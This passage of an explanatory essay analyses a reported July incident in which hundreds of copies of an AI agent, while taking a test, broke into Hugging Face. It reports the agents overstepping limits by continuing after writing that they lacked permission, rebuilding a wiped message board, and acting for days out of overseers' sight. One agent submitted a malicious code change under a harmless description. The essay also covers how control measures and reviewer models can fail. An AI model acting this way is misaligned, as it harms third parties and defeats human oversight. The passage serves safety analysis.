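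Kaplan has a good point about the number of agents. Nearly all of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, so 700 of them joining is much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be. He is also largely right about the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. But he is wrong about collaboration according to both investigations, which found that the agents divided up work, appointed coordinators and settled disputes, whatever we call that. And a badly designed test explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they kept trying to get in after writing that they had no permission.

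Other people worry about existential risk without attributing malice, or even agency, to the machine. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that combine great ability with planning and an awareness of how to gain power. But the machine may need only the ability, because a person can supply the rest. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own, and the people behind it did all the planning. Somebody who wanted to take power permanently could direct a much more capable system in the same way. One objection is that a person can direct only so many systems at once, and that their communications may give the plan away. The July attack weakens this objection, since hundreds of agents organised themselves for days. OpenAI expects attackers to start using such groups of agents deliberately.

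The attack is weak evidence about human extinction either way. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Hugging Face could stop them by cutting off their access. The attack is much stronger evidence about loss of control, which did not require the agents to hate anybody. On 6 July, the day before the test began, OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board that agents had built on the same kind of server. By 8 July the agents had a new one. They then acted outside human direction for days without OpenAI knowing what they were doing.

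### What safety should rest on

The three arguments lead to different advice. If the no-intent argument is right, developers don't need to prepare for a machine that hates us, and can treat AI safety much like the safety of other products. Kaplan takes a similar position, placing responsibility on the people who build, test and use the systems, and recommending good containment. The July agents needed good containment whether or not they had real intentions.

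Anyone who accepts the no-recognition argument will want to improve the system's own understanding of harm, for example by training it on less familiar kinds of loss or telling it who depends on the machines it can reach. This might help prevent accidents like those of the coding agents. It would probably have helped less in July, when agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and carried on. But nobody has tested whether describing Hugging Face's users and what they stood to lose would have stopped more of the agents.

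The no-concern argument implies that developers should train the system's motives. They would stop rewarding models for cheating, remove impossible tasks from training and teach models that giving up is sometimes the right answer. If Jaipersaud and Creager's rule holds more widely, making models treat their assigned goals as less important would also help, since that moves every decision towards refusal. A model that would rather fail a test than break into a company is safer even if it understands the company no better. But developers can check a model's motives only through its behaviour, its written reasoning and rather crude measurements of its internal workings. OpenAI did not intend to train its research model to get round obstacles, and it did not measure how strong that tendency had become until after the attack.

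Limits that work even if an AI system lacks understanding or good motives are the safest foundation, because they help under all three arguments. A demolition firm that cannot fire its charges until an inspector has walked through the building is protected against a planner that misread the address and against one that does not care. OpenAI's report recommends several overlapping, independent controls, on the assumption that a capable model may find a way past any one of them. The July agents did this by exploiting flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's developer had known about.

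Some limits do depend on understanding. OpenAI offers a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent can take them, and says that in preliminary tests the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records examined. The reviewer has to recognise harm and object to it, which models can fail to do. In one case, METR asked GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an episode in which an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A reviewer that shares its training with the agent may also share its blind spots.

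Blocked network connections, expiring credentials and deletions that a user can reverse do not have this weakness, but somebody still has to respond when they fail. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. Staff traced it to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and were already using a server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
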